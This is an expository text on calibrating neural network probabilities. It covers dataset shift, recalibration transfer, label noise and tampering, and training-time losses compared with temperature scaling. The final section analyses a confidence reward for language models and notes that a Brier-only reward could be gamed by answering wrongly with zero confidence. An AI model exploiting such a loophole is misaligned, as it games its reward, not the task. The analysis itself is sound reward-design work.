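The theorems on recalibration assume, as Gupta and Ramdas do, that new cases come from the same source as the calibration set. A deployed network may be applied to patients from another hospital, photographs from another camera or web traffic from another day, and its errors on these data may follow a different pattern.

### Three ways a correct probability becomes wrong

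Suppose a network flags some scans at hospital A as "sick", and a correction gives every flagged scan a probability of 0.8. Half of A's patients are sick, and the network flags 80% of the sick and 20% of the healthy, so 0.8 is exactly right. Hospital B then adopts the network and the correction unchanged. The table shows three separate ways in which B might differ:

| What differs at B | What stays the same | Flagged patients who are sick |
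|---|---|---|
| Base rate: only 10% of patients are sick | How sick and healthy scans look | 31% |
| Inputs: 90% of flagged scans come from an old scanner, compared with 50% at A | The chance of disease for any given scan | 72% |
| Relation between inputs and labels: a stricter definition excludes a quarter of the flagged patients A would call sick | The mix of scans | 60% |

With the lower base rate, the network flags 80 of every 100 sick patients and 180 of every 900 healthy ones, so 31% of flagged patients (80/260) are sick. In the scanner example, 90% of the patients flagged on the new scanner are sick, compared with 70% on the old one. The overall rate is 80% with an even mix of scanners and 72% with B's mix.

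These changes need different repairs. For the base rate, shifting the log-odds by −2.2, as in the earlier hospital example, turns a prediction of 0.8 into 0.31. For the scanners, B could give old-scanner cases more weight when it refits the correction. For the new definition, B would need new labels because it can't infer the definition from the scans.

### Artificial corruption

Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, ran the first large comparison of uncertainty methods on changing data. They trained ResNets on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, fitted a temperature on unchanged validation images, and then tested the networks on images with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, at five strengths. They also trained a network to predict clicks on online advertisements and replaced more and more of its input values with random ones. The table gives the median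 and upper quartile of the ECE across the altered datasets:

| Data | Uncorrected | Temperature scaling | Ensemble of ten | MC-Dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, median | 0.127 | 0.049 | 0.037 | 0.034 |
| CIFAR-10, upper quartile | 0.288 | 0.180 | 0.110 | 0.174 |
| ImageNet, median | 0.102 | 0.072 | 0.032 | 0.043 |
| ImageNet, upper quartile | 0.164 | 0.129 | 0.053 | 0.109 |
| Ad clicks, median | 0.097 | 0.113 | 0.100 | 0.085 |
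| Ad clicks, upper quartile | 0.135 | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.116 |

Temperature scaling calibrated predictions well on unchanged images and still helped on distorted ones, but the ensemble did better as the distortion grew. In the earlier margin example, a temperature of 2.16 lowers the confidence from 95% to 80%, which matches the accuracy. If distortion then lowers the accuracy to 60% without changing the margins, the confidence stays at 80%, and matching the new accuracy would require a temperature of 7.4.

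On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave a worse ECE and Brier score than no correction. This would happen if the network was slightly underconfident on the original data, because the fitted temperature would then be below 1 and would sharpen every later prediction. The ensemble had the best median Brier score on the advertising data but no advantage in ECE.

In a text experiment, Ovadia and colleagues trained a network on posts from ten newsgroups and tested it on posts from ten others, so none of its classes was correct for the test posts. Temperature scaling hardly raised the network's uncertainty on these unfamiliar posts. Only the ensemble was consistently more uncertain about them.

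More recent pretrained networks have the same problem. *Beyond Accuracy* (Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 image encoders, most of them pretrained on satellite or everyday photographs. The study kept each encoder's weights fixed, trained a small classifier on its output, and fitted a temperature on 400 clean images. Simulated cloud of medium severity cut average accuracy from 84% to 34%. Under this cloud, temperature scaling raised the ECE from 0.400 to 0.403 for encoders pretrained on satellite or aerial images, and from 0.241 to 0.251 for general-purpose encoders. All these classifiers were nearly calibrated on clean images, with an average ECE below 0.04, so the fitted temperatures were probably close to 1 and had little effect on either clean or cloudy images.

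Ensembles also helped less than they had in 2019. Lehmann and colleagues combined five classifiers, which lowered the ECE somewhat under medium cloud but left most of the error. For one encoder, the ensemble lowered the ECE by 0.026 under medium cloud and raised it by 0.027 under the heaviest cloud. The ensemble probably helped less because all five classifiers used the same encoder and so shared its weaknesses, whereas Ovadia and colleagues had trained ten complete networks. A Gaussian-process classifier roughly halved the ECE under severe cloud but tripled it on clean images.

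### New hospitals and new scanners

Artificial distortions may not resemble the changes that a network meets in practice. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, therefore used eight tasks with real changes. Four were medical: chest X-rays and retinal photographs from new sites, mammograms from other scanners, and tissue slides with different staining. They trained 420 models and reached several practical conclusions:

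- Classifiers fine-tuned from large pretrained models were better calibrated on changed data than those trained from scratch, whichever correction they used.
- For single networks, adding unrelated pictures of textures to the calibration set improved calibration on changed data. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary calibration images worked well.
- A correction designed for changing data, which adjusts the temperature by how unusual an input is, had mixed effects.
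- For ensembles, correcting each member before averaging worked better on changed data, while correcting the average worked better on unchanged data.

The texture pictures were unrelated to any of the tasks, so they could not have adapted the correction to a particular scanner. More likely, they made the correction reduce confidence in general, which would also explain why this remedy often worsened calibration on unchanged images. In ensembles, averaging calibrated members produces underconfidence, which probably offsets some of the overconfidence caused by a change in the data.

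Roschewitz and colleagues did not refit any correction on labelled cases from the new site, so their experiments do not show how many local cases a hospital needs. Arithmetic gives a rough idea for the simplest change. If only the base rate differs and 10% of local patients are sick, estimating it from $n$ labelled patients gives the shift in log-odds a standard error of

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n \times 0.1 \times 0.9}}$$

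With 100 patients, about ten of them sick, the standard error is 0.33 in log-odds, so the corrected probability of 0.31 could easily fall anywhere from 0.24 to 0.38. With 1,000 patients, the range narrows to between 0.29 and 0.33. If the slope has also changed, correcting it would require more cases, and a hospital cannot know beforehand that only the base rate has changed.

### Corrections moved between tasks and language models

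Ma, Schell and colleagues (2026), in *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence*, measured how well corrections transfer between sets of mathematics questions and between language models. They used the average probability of the tokens in a model's final answer as its confidence. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model was right on 82% of the questions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school problems, and on 35% of those in the harder GSMHard. The table gives the change in ECE relative to no correction, so negative numbers are improvements:

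| Correction fitted on | Applied to | Isotonic regression | Temperature scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, GSM8K | Llama, GSMHard | −0.209 | −0.083 |
| Llama, GSMHard | Llama, GSM8K | +0.189 | +0.213 |
| Llama, GSM8K | Qwen, GSM8K | −0.003 | −0.002 |
| Qwen, GSM8K | Llama, GSM8K | +0.458 | +0.658 |

Llama was overconfident on both the easy and the hard questions. A correction fitted on the easy questions lowered its confidence on the hard ones too little, while one fitted on the hard questions lowered its confidence on the easy ones far too much.

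The largest failure came from applying Qwen's temperature to Llama, which raised Llama's ECE from 0.166 to 0.824. Qwen's token probabilities were so extreme that its fitted temperature was 3.9, compared with 1.8 for Llama. The ECE of 0.824 equals Llama's accuracy on these questions, so the corrected confidences must have been close to zero.

Recalibration can still help on data unlike the calibration set. *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (2026) reports a method with an ECE of 0.08 on languages absent from its calibration data, compared with 0.14 for raw token probabilities. But a variant built on token probabilities did worse than the raw probabilities when it was calibrated on one set of mathematics problems and applied to another. In *Beyond Post-Hoc Temperature Scaling* (2026), temperature scaling removed only part of Mistral-7B's overconfidence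 on unfamiliar data.

### Click prediction from one day to the next

The data changed a lot in the studies so far, and most of the corrections were fitted on older or different data. Liu (2026), in *How Much Fresh Data Should CTR Recalibration Use?*, studied a milder case, in which a company refits its correction every day on the most recent data. The data covered 40 million advertisement views from ten days in October 2014, about 17% of which led to a click. Liu trained logistic regression and two deep networks, DeepFM and DCN-v2, on five days of data and tested them on each of the next four days. A second round started one day later. Liu fitted Platt scaling and isotonic regression on the six hours before each test period, which contained between 620,000 and a million views.

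Liu applied two corrections to three models over eight test periods, making 48 recalibrations, and repeated them all with three random seeds. Depending on the seed, 14 to 17 of the 48 raised the ECE. The best result in the main run was for DCN-v2, whose ECE fell by 61%, from 0.0098 to 0.0038. In the worst case, Platt scaling raised the ECE of the logistic regression from 0.0054 to 0.0112 on the fourth day. The results for logistic regression were stable across seeds, but many of the changes for the deep networks were no larger than the variation between seeds. The study therefore gives better evidence of how often recalibration raised the ECE overall than of whether it did so in any particular deep-network case.

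Liu argues that a lack of data is unlikely to be the main cause, because a million cases are enough to estimate Platt scaling's slope and shift almost exactly. The better explanation is that the model's bias changed between those six hours and the following day. In the worst case, its average prediction was 0.71 percentage points too low during the evening used for fitting, but 0.31 points too high the next day. Raising all the predictions by about 0.71 points would leave the next day's predictions about 1.02 points too high, close to the measured ECE of 1.12 points.

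Liu then tested the rule that recalibration does harm if removing the earlier bias would leave a larger bias on the new day. In the main run, this rule was right for 42 of the 48 recalibrations, while always predicting "no harm" was right for 32. With another seed, the rule was right for 46, but with a third it was right for only 33, hardly better than the 31 for "no harm". The difference in average bias therefore explains much, but not all, of the harm.

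Another experiment separated the amount of data from the time it covered. The table counts harmful recalibrations out of 36, leaving out the day right after training because its test period changes with the length of the fitting period:

| Data used for the fit | Median number of views | Harmful, range over three seeds |
|---|---|---|
| Preceding hour | 93,000 | 15–18 |
| Preceding 6 hours | 740,000 | 13–17 |
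| Preceding 12 hours | 1,860,000 | 3–5 |
| Sample of those 12 hours | 93,000 | 4–7 |
| Preceding 24 hours | 3,830,000 | 9–11 |

A sample spread over 12 hours achieved 88% of the full period's advantage over a single hour, using a twentieth of the data. Views from the same hour probably share a temporary bias, so a million of them contain much less information about the next day than a million independent cases would. The rise in harm at 24 hours may come from including the night and morning, but Liu could not separate the effect of the time of day from that of the age of the data.

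The ECE did not rise steadily with the number of days since training. The ECE measured during the fitting period predicted the next day's poorly, with a correlation of about 0.39, so using it to decide when to recalibrate brought no benefit in the second round. A randomly shuffled test set would also have been misleading, since for logistic regression it gave an ECE only 55 to 62% of the value on the first day after training.

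The effects in this study were small in absolute terms. No ECE before recalibration exceeded 0.012, and recalibration changed profits in a simulated auction by between −0.21% and +0.26%. There was little calibration error to remove, so even a small mismatch between the two periods could outweigh the gain.

### One temperature or a flexible curve

*Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers* (Virdee, 2026) compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression under four operating conditions, C1 to C4, within one dataset. In the table, a calibration slope of 1 means the predictions are well scaled, and a slope below 1 means they are too extreme.

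| Condition | Brier change, temperature | Brier change, isotonic | Slope, temperature | Slope, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling slightly improved the Brier score in all four conditions, while isotonic regression made it clearly worse in three. The two methods did not differ significantly in how well they separated the classes. The very low slopes for isotonic regression may be partly due to outputs of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite before any clipping.

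This evidence is limited. Virdee describes the comparison as pre-registered, but fixed the hypotheses after an initial pooled analysis had hidden the differences between conditions, and before "the analysis was finalized". The paper gives no confidence intervals for the Brier scores and does not specify the dataset, the classifier, the size of the calibration set or the nature of the four conditions. If the calibration set was small, isotonic regression could have done badly even if the data had not changed.

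Simple corrections do not always transfer better than flexible ones. Isotonic regression improved Llama's calibration more than temperature scaling did when both were fitted on easy questions and applied to hard ones. In the click study, Platt scaling gave the lower average error in one round and isotonic regression in the other.

### What each remedy needs

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, compared most of the available remedies on language models that judge whether another model's answer is correct. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, for 40 answers in each of eight tasks, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. The main experiment used eight judges and every ordered pair of tasks, for a total of 448 transfers from one task to another. A transferred correction used 24 labelled answers from the first task, and a local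 correction used 16 from the second.

| Correction | Data from the new task | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling from one other task | none | −0.052 | 34% |
| Temperature from one other task | none | −0.147 | 13% |
| Temperature from all seven other tasks | none | −0.163 | 17% |
| Platt scaling with importance weights | unlabelled | −0.052 | 34% |
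| Base-rate correction | unlabelled | +0.023 | 49% |
| Platt scaling on the new task | 16 labels | −0.136 | 12% |
| Temperature on the new task | 16 labels | −0.171 | 9% |

**Fresh labels** gave the best result, even though the local corrections used fewer labels than the corrections from other tasks. Sixteen labels were enough because the judges were so badly calibrated (average ECE 0.39) that almost any sensible local correction helped. Sixteen labels would be useless for the click models, whose errors were around one percentage point, because a click rate observed over 16 views has a standard error of about nine points.

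Platt scaling transferred worse than temperature scaling, probably because its shift term carries over the old task's accuracy. In a fifth of the fits on another task, the slope fell almost to zero, so the correction gave every answer nearly the same probability. Transfer was also riskier for stronger judges. For four newer models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, Platt scaling fitted on another task made results worse in 55% of transfers, while fitting it on 16 labels from the new task lowered the Brier score by 0.118 on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the same contrast, but it was the only frontier model tested.

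**Importance weights** need unlabelled cases from the new population. If $w(x)$ is how much more common an input $x$ is there than in the calibration data, then for any correction $g$ of the score $S$ and any loss $\ell$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{new}}\bigl[\ell(g(S), Y)\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{\text{old}}\bigl[w(X)\,\ell(g(S), Y)\bigr]$$

In the scanner example, flagged cases from the old scanner get a weight of 0.9/0.5 = 1.8 and those from the new one get 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. The weighted share of sick patients at A is then 72%, the same as at B. The weighting makes the estimate less precise, because 1,000 cases with these weights give only about as much precision as 610 equally weighted ones.

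The identity holds only if the relation between inputs and labels is unchanged and every kind of input in the new population also occurs in the old one. Afrin and Shihab first checked their weights on a constructed example that met both conditions, where weighting lowered the Brier score from 0.324 to 0.256. On the real tasks, a classifier could distinguish one task's questions from another's almost perfectly. With so little overlap, the estimated weights were nearly equal for all the old cases, and weighting had no effect.

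The base-rate correction estimates the new share of each class from the model's scores on unlabelled data and adjusts the predictions to match. It worked on constructed data in which only the base rate had changed, but made results worse on the real tasks, where other things had changed too.

Calibration on several domains needs labelled data from a range of earlier settings, and helps if the new setting resembles their average. Pooling seven tasks gave a slightly larger average gain than using a single task, but also worsened results in slightly more transfers. The uncertainty intervals overlap widely, so the benefit of pooling is unclear.

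*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) sets the temperature without labels, choosing the value that brings a general-purpose model's predictions on the new data closest to those of a model trained for the task. The task-trained model usually becomes somewhat overconfident on changed data, so the general-purpose model will tend to be overconfident too.

No recalibration method that uses only unlabelled data can work for every change. Afrin and Shihab prove this with two populations that have identical inputs but different probabilities of a positive label, 1/4 in one and 3/4 in the other. Such a method must give the same answer for both, so it is wrong by at least 1/4 for one of them. Afrin and Shihab also tested a statistical check that uses labels to detect when a correction transfers badly. Even with 1,024 labels from each population, the check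 detected only 13% of the harmful cases, so those labels would usually be better used to fit a new correction.

### Wrong labels in the calibration set

Recalibration treats the held-out labels as the truth. Suppose a two-class network is right 95% of the time and 5% of the calibration labels are wrong at random. The network will seem to be right on

$$0.95 \times 0.95 + 0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.905$$

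of the cases, and the correction will lower its confidence to about 90%. A larger calibration set only makes the wrong figure more precise, and a test set with the same rate of errors will seem to confirm it. If the error rate $e$ is known, the true accuracy is $(0.905 - e)/(1 - 2e)$, which gives back 95%. This repair fails if mistakes are more common on difficult cases.

Someone who tampers with labels can choose which ones to change. In a calibration set of 1,000 cases with equal margins and an accuracy of 80%, relabelling 100 of the network's mistakes as correct would raise the fitted confidence to 90%. Histogram binning with 15 equal bins is easier to manipulate locally, because changing seven labels can move one bin by ten points. Temperature scaling has a different weakness when margins vary, because cases with larger margins have more influence on the fit. At a temperature of 2.16,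 a mislabelled case with a margin of 30 has more than ten times the effect of one with a margin of 3. It would therefore be worth having an expert check the labels of the network's most confident apparent mistakes.

Correct labels can also distort recalibration if they omit disagreement among people. If 60% of people would choose one answer and the dataset records only the majority's choice, a correction fitted on those labels will push confidence towards 100%. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) compared corrected predictions with the full spread of people's answers, using language models of up to 340 million parameters and small image networks. Temperature scaling fitted on single labels left a gap in all nine combinations of model and dataset, and the gap was about thirty times larger for language than for images. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern.

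## Experiments that set training-time methods against post-hoc recalibration

Post-hoc recalibration uses held-out data to correct an overconfident network's probabilities without changing the network. Training-time methods change how the network is trained so that its probabilities need less correction. Experiments on these methods often compare the modified network with an ordinary one that has not been recalibrated, although fitting a temperature takes little time. It is fairer to measure both networks before and after the same recalibration, and doing so reverses some of the rankings.

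### Losses that hold confidence down

With ordinary log loss, a larger margin on a correctly classified training example always lowers the loss, so confidence keeps growing. Training-time methods remove or weaken this effect.

With $K$ classes, label smoothing replaces the usual targets $y_k$, which are 1 for the right class and 0 for the others, with

$$t_k = (1-\varepsilon)\,y_k + \frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

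Wang, Feng and Zhang (2021), in *Rethinking Calibration of Deep Neural Networks*, point out that label smoothing adds a penalty on confident outputs to the ordinary log loss. The loss on a training case is then lowest at a finite margin. With two classes and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the target is 0.95 and the best margin is $\log(0.95/0.05) \approx 2.9$. This margin depends on $\varepsilon$, not on the network's accuracy on new cases. The network in the earlier margin example, which is right on 80% of new cases, would need $\varepsilon = 0.4$ to bring the target down to 0.8.

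Mixup blends the inputs $x_i$ and $x_j$ of two training cases, and their labels, as follows:

$$\tilde{x} = \lambda x_i + (1-\lambda)x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = \lambda y_i + (1-\lambda)y_j$$

where $\lambda$ is a random number between 0 and 1. For an image that is 70% cat and 30% dog, log loss is lowest when the network gives "cat" a probability of 0.7, so larger logits eventually raise the loss.

Focal loss reduces the weight of cases that the network already classifies confidently. If $p$ is the probability of the right class, the loss is

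$$-(1-p)^{\gamma}\log p$$

and $\gamma = 0$ gives ordinary log loss. Mukhoti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020), in *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss*, proved that the gradient for the last layer's weights equals the log-loss gradient times

$$g(p,\gamma) = (1-p)^{\gamma} - \gamma\,p\,(1-p)^{\gamma-1}\log p$$

With $\gamma = 3$, this factor is 1.29 at $p = 0.1$, 0.38 at $p = 0.5$ and 0.004 at $p = 0.9$. Training therefore almost stops enlarging a case's margin once its confidence reaches 90%. If $\gamma$ is too large, the gradient vanishes while predictions are still ambiguous, and training fails.

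Focal loss is not a proper scoring rule. For example, if an event has a true probability of 0.8, the expected two-class focal loss with $\gamma = 3$ is lowest at a prediction of about 0.59. When a network can memorise its training labels, the loss is still lowest when it assigns each label a probability of 1, so focal loss only slows the growth of confidence. It can improve calibration because its bias towards underconfidence offsets the overconfidence caused by overfitting. On a dataset too large to memorise, the same bias should make a network underconfident.

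Some methods add a measure of calibration error to the log loss. The usual ECE is hard to minimise this way because a case moves abruptly from one bin to the next. Soft binning instead divides each case among nearby bins according to its distance from their centres, so the error changes smoothly with confidence. The kernel measure of Kumar, Sarawagi and Jain (2018) needs no bins. If $r_i$ is 1 minus the confidence for a right answer and 0 minus the confidence for a wrong one, the squared measure is

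$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i,j} r_i\, r_j\, k(p_i, p_j)$$

where $p_i$ is the confidence and $k$ is large for similar confidences, for example $e^{-|p_i-p_j|}$. The sum is large when cases with similar confidences have errors in the same direction.

These penalties can encourage the overconfidence they are meant to prevent if they are computed on the training cases. When a network classifies all of those cases correctly, every $r_i$ is positive, and the penalty is smallest when every confidence is 1.

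### Rankings before and after temperature scaling

Mukhoti and colleagues trained networks with several losses on 11 combinations of a dataset and a network design, nine for images and two for text. They measured the ECE before and after temperature scaling, choosing the temperature that gave the lowest ECE on validation data. Averaged over the 11 combinations, the results were:

| Training loss | Test error | ECE before | ECE after |
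|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 18.1% | 11.8% | 2.7% |
| Log loss with the kernel penalty | 18.3% | 10.8% | 3.2% |
| Label smoothing, strength 0.05 | 18.1% | 6.6% | 3.9% |
| Brier score | 18.7% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| Focal loss with varying $\gamma$ | 18.0% | 4.0% | 1.7% |

Label smoothing had a lower ECE than log loss on 10 of the 11 combinations before temperature scaling, but a higher ECE on all 11 afterwards. The kernel penalty hardly helped before scaling, as one would expect if the networks fitted their training sets almost perfectly.

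After temperature scaling, focal loss gave a lower expected calibration error (ECE) than log loss on all 11 combinations of network and dataset. Some of the differences are negligible, such as 1.07% against 1.09% for a ResNet on CIFAR-10, and about a third of the average advantage comes from a single network on Tiny-ImageNet. Still, a consistent advantage with no average drop in accuracy is good evidence for this version of focal loss. Temperature scaling alone, however, reduced the ECE of ordinary networks to 2.7%, compared with 4.0% for focal loss alone.

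Wang and colleagues made a similar comparison with a 32-layer ResNet on three image datasets and a smaller network on newsgroup posts. They also tested a penalty on the absolute size of the logits (the L1 norm). The table gives the ECE in percent before and after temperature scaling, averaged over five runs:

| Training loss | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Newsgroups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
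| Log loss | 3.03 → 0.72 | 6.43 → 0.95 | 19.53 → 1.35 | 20.82 → 3.11 |
| Label smoothing | 1.84 → 1.35 | 2.72 → 2.54 | 2.27 → 1.37 | 5.85 → 5.22 |
| Logit penalty | 1.85 → 1.22 | 2.93 → 2.71 | 8.07 → 3.92 | 13.31 → 2.71 |
| Focal loss | 1.01 → 0.80 | 3.00 → 1.39 | 2.34 → 2.14 | 3.82 → 3.77 |

Every modified loss was better than log loss before temperature scaling. After scaling, log loss was better in 11 of the 12 comparisons, although its advantage over label smoothing on CIFAR-100 was tiny. With histogram binning instead of temperature scaling, log loss was better in all 12.

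The two studies agree on label smoothing but disagree on focal loss. One likely reason is that they applied it at different strengths. Wang and colleagues chose the $\gamma$ that gave the lowest ECE before recalibration, which was 5 for CIFAR-100 and the newsgroup posts. This lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on CIFAR-100 and 14 on the posts. Mukhoti and colleagues used $\gamma = 5$ only when the predicted probability of the correct class was below 0.2, and $\gamma = 3$ otherwise. In a further test by Wang and colleagues, focal loss with $\gamma = 1$ gave the lowest ECE on the newsgroup posts after temperature scaling. Mild focal loss can therefore help a network that will be recalibrated, but a $\gamma$ chosen to make recalibration unnecessary can do harm.

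Some papers still compare models without post-hoc recalibration. In *Beta Distribution Learning for Reliable Roadway Crash Risk Assessment*, Elallaf, Jacobs and colleagues (2025) trained a network to output a Beta distribution over the risk of a fatal crash from satellite images. With images at several scales, the network's ECE was 0.088, compared with 0.107 for the best earlier model. With images at one scale, its ECE was 0.173, compared with 0.101. Recalibrating both models could easily remove or reverse the 0.019 difference in the multi-scale comparison.

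### How a penalty can hinder recalibration

A penalty can make average confidence match average accuracy without making confidence right for either easy or hard cases. Suppose half of the test cases are easy and half are hard, and two networks both get 95% of the easy ones and 73% of the hard ones right. One was trained with log loss and the other with a penalty on confidence:

| | Log loss | With a penalty |
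|---|---|---|
| Margins, easy and hard | 6 and 2 | 2.2 and 1.4 |
| Confidence, easy and hard | 0.998 and 0.88 | 0.90 and 0.80 |
| ECE before scaling | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Best temperature | 2.0 | 0.99 |
| ECE after scaling | 0.00 | 0.06 |

The network trained with log loss is overconfident on both easy and hard cases, and one temperature corrects both. The other network is underconfident on the easy cases and overconfident on the hard ones. A single temperature moves both confidences in the same direction, so it cannot correct both. Wang and colleagues found signs of this on CIFAR-10, where the modified networks' best temperatures were between 0.76 and 0.96 and the networks were still overconfident on uncertain cases after temperature correction.

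A more flexible correction, such as isotonic regression, could repair the penalised network in the table because its two groups still have different confidences. If the penalty had given every case a confidence of 0.84, no correction could separate the two groups again, and the best possible Brier score would be 0.134 instead of 0.122. The ECE would be zero in both situations, so it cannot measure this loss of separation.

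Wang and colleagues looked for such damage in the logits. For each training image, they recorded the pass through the data after which the network always classified it correctly. Images learned late are presumably harder. After training with log loss, the largest logits covered a wide range and differed somewhat between images learned early and late. Label smoothing and the logit penalty compressed them into a narrow range with little difference between the two groups. This supports the explanation, but comparing log loss after recalibration would have tested more directly whether useful information was lost.

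Research on failure prediction, which uses low confidence to pick out likely errors, has produced similar results. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Confidence Calibration for Failure Prediction*, found that most calibration methods were useless or harmful for this purpose. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Confidence Estimation*, reported the same problem for most methods of estimating confidence.

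If penalising confidence hinders recalibration, rewarding it might help, so Wang and colleagues tested an inverse focal loss, $-(1+p)^{\gamma}\log p$, which gives more weight to confident cases. It generally made networks more overconfident before recalibration. After temperature scaling, it gave a lower ECE than log loss on both CIFAR datasets but not on the house-number dataset, and no single loss was best on every dataset.

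### Tuning a penalty also takes held-out data

Training-time methods still need held-out data to choose the strength of the penalty. The training set cannot be used for this, just as it cannot be used to fit a temperature, because a network that is right on all its training cases looks best calibrated on them with no penalty.

The best strength also varies between tasks. Wang and colleagues found that the best $\gamma$ ranged from 1 for the house-number dataset to 5 for CIFAR-100. When they trained on increasingly large subsets of CIFAR-10, the best strength for each of the three penalties fell as accuracy rose. A strength chosen on one dataset may therefore be wrong for another, or for the same dataset after it has grown.

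The strengths of the modified losses were chosen by ECE on the test data, which favoured those losses in the comparison before recalibration. In practice, a developer would choose the strength on a validation set and train a new network for each candidate, so five candidates would take five training runs. Temperature scaling can try hundreds of temperatures on the outputs of one network.

Temperature scaling does not need a large validation set. Wang and colleagues varied the set's size from 1,000 to 5,000 images, and from 200 to 1,000 newsgroup posts. Temperature scaling gave a low ECE even with the small sets, whereas histogram binning needed more examples. Log loss kept its overall advantage across these sizes.

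The best counterexample comes from Mukhoti and colleagues, who derived a rule for choosing $\gamma$ from the gradient formula and used it on all 11 combinations without tuning it for each. The rule has settings that they chose by judgement and checked in experiments, but later users can apply it without using their own labelled data to choose $\gamma$.

### Refining first and calibrating afterwards

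In *Rethinking Early Stopping*, Berta and colleagues recommend stopping training when the validation loss, measured after temperature scaling, is lowest. This lets a developer use training to separate the classes and held-out data to set the level of confidence.

They showed why this division can work in a model with two equally common classes, whose inputs follow Gaussian distributions with different means and the same spread. Suppose the spread is one unit in every direction. Let $w^*$ be the weights that give the true probabilities and $w$ the weights that a linear classifier has learned. Its error rate and its refinement error depend only on

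$$a = \frac{w \cdot w^*}{\|w\|}$$

which measures how well the direction of $w$ matches that of $w^*$. The classifier is calibrated when the length $\|w\|$ equals $a$. With $a = 2$, for example, it is wrong on 16% of cases whatever its length. If its length is 4, it is overconfident, and a temperature of 2 corrects it perfectly. Training has to find the right direction, but one number fitted afterwards can fix the length.

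In tests on images, Berta and colleagues held out 10% of the training data and trained each network ten times. The table compares two stopping rules, with temperature scaling after both:

| Dataset and network | Log loss: lowest validation loss | Log loss: lowest loss after scaling | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.161 | 0.154 | +0.5 |
| CIFAR-10, wide ResNet | 0.123 | 0.120 | +0.4 |
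| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 1.015 | 0.983 | −0.2 |
| CIFAR-100, wide ResNet | 0.798 | 0.771 | +0.1 |
| House numbers, ResNet-18 | 0.120 | 0.119 | +0.1 |
| House numbers, wide ResNet | 0.109 | 0.109 | 0.0 |

The new rule lowered the log loss by 2 to 4% on the CIFAR datasets and made almost no difference on the house-number dataset. These gains are in addition to those from temperature scaling and require no extra training runs.

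The rule is less reliable with small validation sets. On tabular data, its advantage became apparent only at about 10,000 cases, 1,600 of them for validation. With fewer cases, the results were noisy. A version with five-fold cross-validation did no better on the larger datasets, so fitting and evaluating the temperature on the same validation cases was not the main problem.

A developer who plans to recalibrate should also choose the strength of label smoothing or focal loss by validation loss after temperature scaling. Choosing the strength with the lowest ECE before scaling, as Wang and colleagues did, can select a strong penalty that lowers accuracy and leaves little for temperature scaling to correct.

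### A guarantee for L2-regularised training

Guo and colleagues had found that weight decay improves calibration. Fujisawa and Futami proved a related result for two-class problems. Their learner minimises the average squared loss plus $\lambda\|f\|^2$, where $\|f\|$ measures the size of the fitted function and is at most 1. On the $n$ training cases, the smooth calibration error is then at most

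$$\sqrt{\lambda + \mathrm{err}}$$

where err is the gap between the objective that training reached and its lowest possible value.

The proof applies the argument of Błasiok and colleagues to the training loss. It requires that a gently corrected function always belongs to the family of functions the learner searches. Fujisawa and Futami proved that this condition holds for one common family, based on the Laplace kernel, when there is a single input variable, but it fails when there are more.

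For several inputs, they proved a weaker bound on the error for new cases. If the kernel's values are at most 1 and the learner finds the exact minimum, the smooth calibration error is at most

$$\sqrt{\lambda + \frac{20}{\sqrt{\lambda n}} + \sqrt{\frac{2\log(2/\delta)}{n}}}$$

with probability $1-\delta$. Even with the best $\lambda$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this falls below 1, the largest possible error, only at about 3,100 training cases, and below 0.1 only at about 2.7 billion.

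The result shows that ordinary regularised training can in principle produce calibrated predictions without held-out data. It does not cover deep networks, whose weight decay penalises individual weights instead of the size of the whole function. Calibrated predictions can also be uninformative. In one simulation with a very large $\lambda$, kernel logistic regression predicted the base rate for every case, and its calibration error approached zero. Choosing a $\lambda$ that keeps the predictions informative still requires held-out data or cross-validation.

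### Rewarding language models for calibrated confidence

Reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one gives a language model no reason to report doubt. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, ask the model to write its confidence $q$ after its answer and subtract a Brier score from the reward. With $c = 1$ for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

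$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

If an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model states confidence $q$, the expected reward is $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. For a given answer, this is highest when $q = p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's probability as its confidence.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier score alone, a model could earn the maximum by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence. Log loss would be an unsuitable replacement for the Brier score because it has no upper limit. With log loss, an honest 50% guess would earn $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence would earn 0.

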